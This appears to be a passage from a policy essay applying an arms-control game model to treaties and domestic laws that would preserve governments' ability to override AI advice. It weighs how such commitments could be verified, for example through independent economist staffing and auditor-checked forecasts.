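False accusations would be a bigger problem for an agreement to keep the freedom to override AI advice than for arms control. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state may fail to notice cheating but never accuses an innocent rival. That is a reasonable simplification for missiles but not for AI advice, because outsiders can't tell whether a government that follows the advice agrees with it or is just deferring to it.

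In the two-government game, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a false accusation ends an honest government's deal. With δ at 0.9, the promise then holds only if the yearly chance of catching a government that is deferring is at least 24%, compared with 7% when there are no false accusations. If the evidence can't distinguish honest governments from deferring ones, both are equally likely to be accused, and the promise fails however patient the governments are.

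To tell whether a government was deferring to AI advice, a rival would need the briefing papers, the officials' own drafts and everything they typed into the system. Those records would also reveal the government's negotiating positions and military plans, so even a government that never deferred would refuse to hand them over. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for the same reason.

Governments could promise something easier to observe, but most of the options are easy to fake. Ministers required to override 10% of 200 recommendations a year would override 20 trivial ones, such as those on parking permits and letterheads. Outsiders couldn't check a compulsory two-day pause before each decision, because they don't know when the advice arrived. The companies that supply AI systems could keep records of official use, but a government can avoid this by running a downloaded model on its own computers.

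Staffing is harder to fake. A treaty could require each finance ministry to employ enough economists to produce a budget forecast without AI, and to publish one every year. Rival governments could check the forecast and perhaps interview the economists without seeing any secrets. This wouldn't show that ministers listened to the economists, but it would preserve the skills a government needs to refuse AI advice. Governments would also have little reason to cheat, because complying would cost only a few dozen salaries.

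An agreement between political parties at home would be easier to enforce than a treaty. Parliament could pass a law requiring the treasury to record its own forecast before it sees the AI's, and the national auditor could check the records without sharing them with a foreign power. The law would bind whichever party won the next election, so neither would gain an advantage by promising to skip the step. But the winner could use its majority to repeal the law, and might well do so if a foreign rival without such a law seemed to be pulling ahead.
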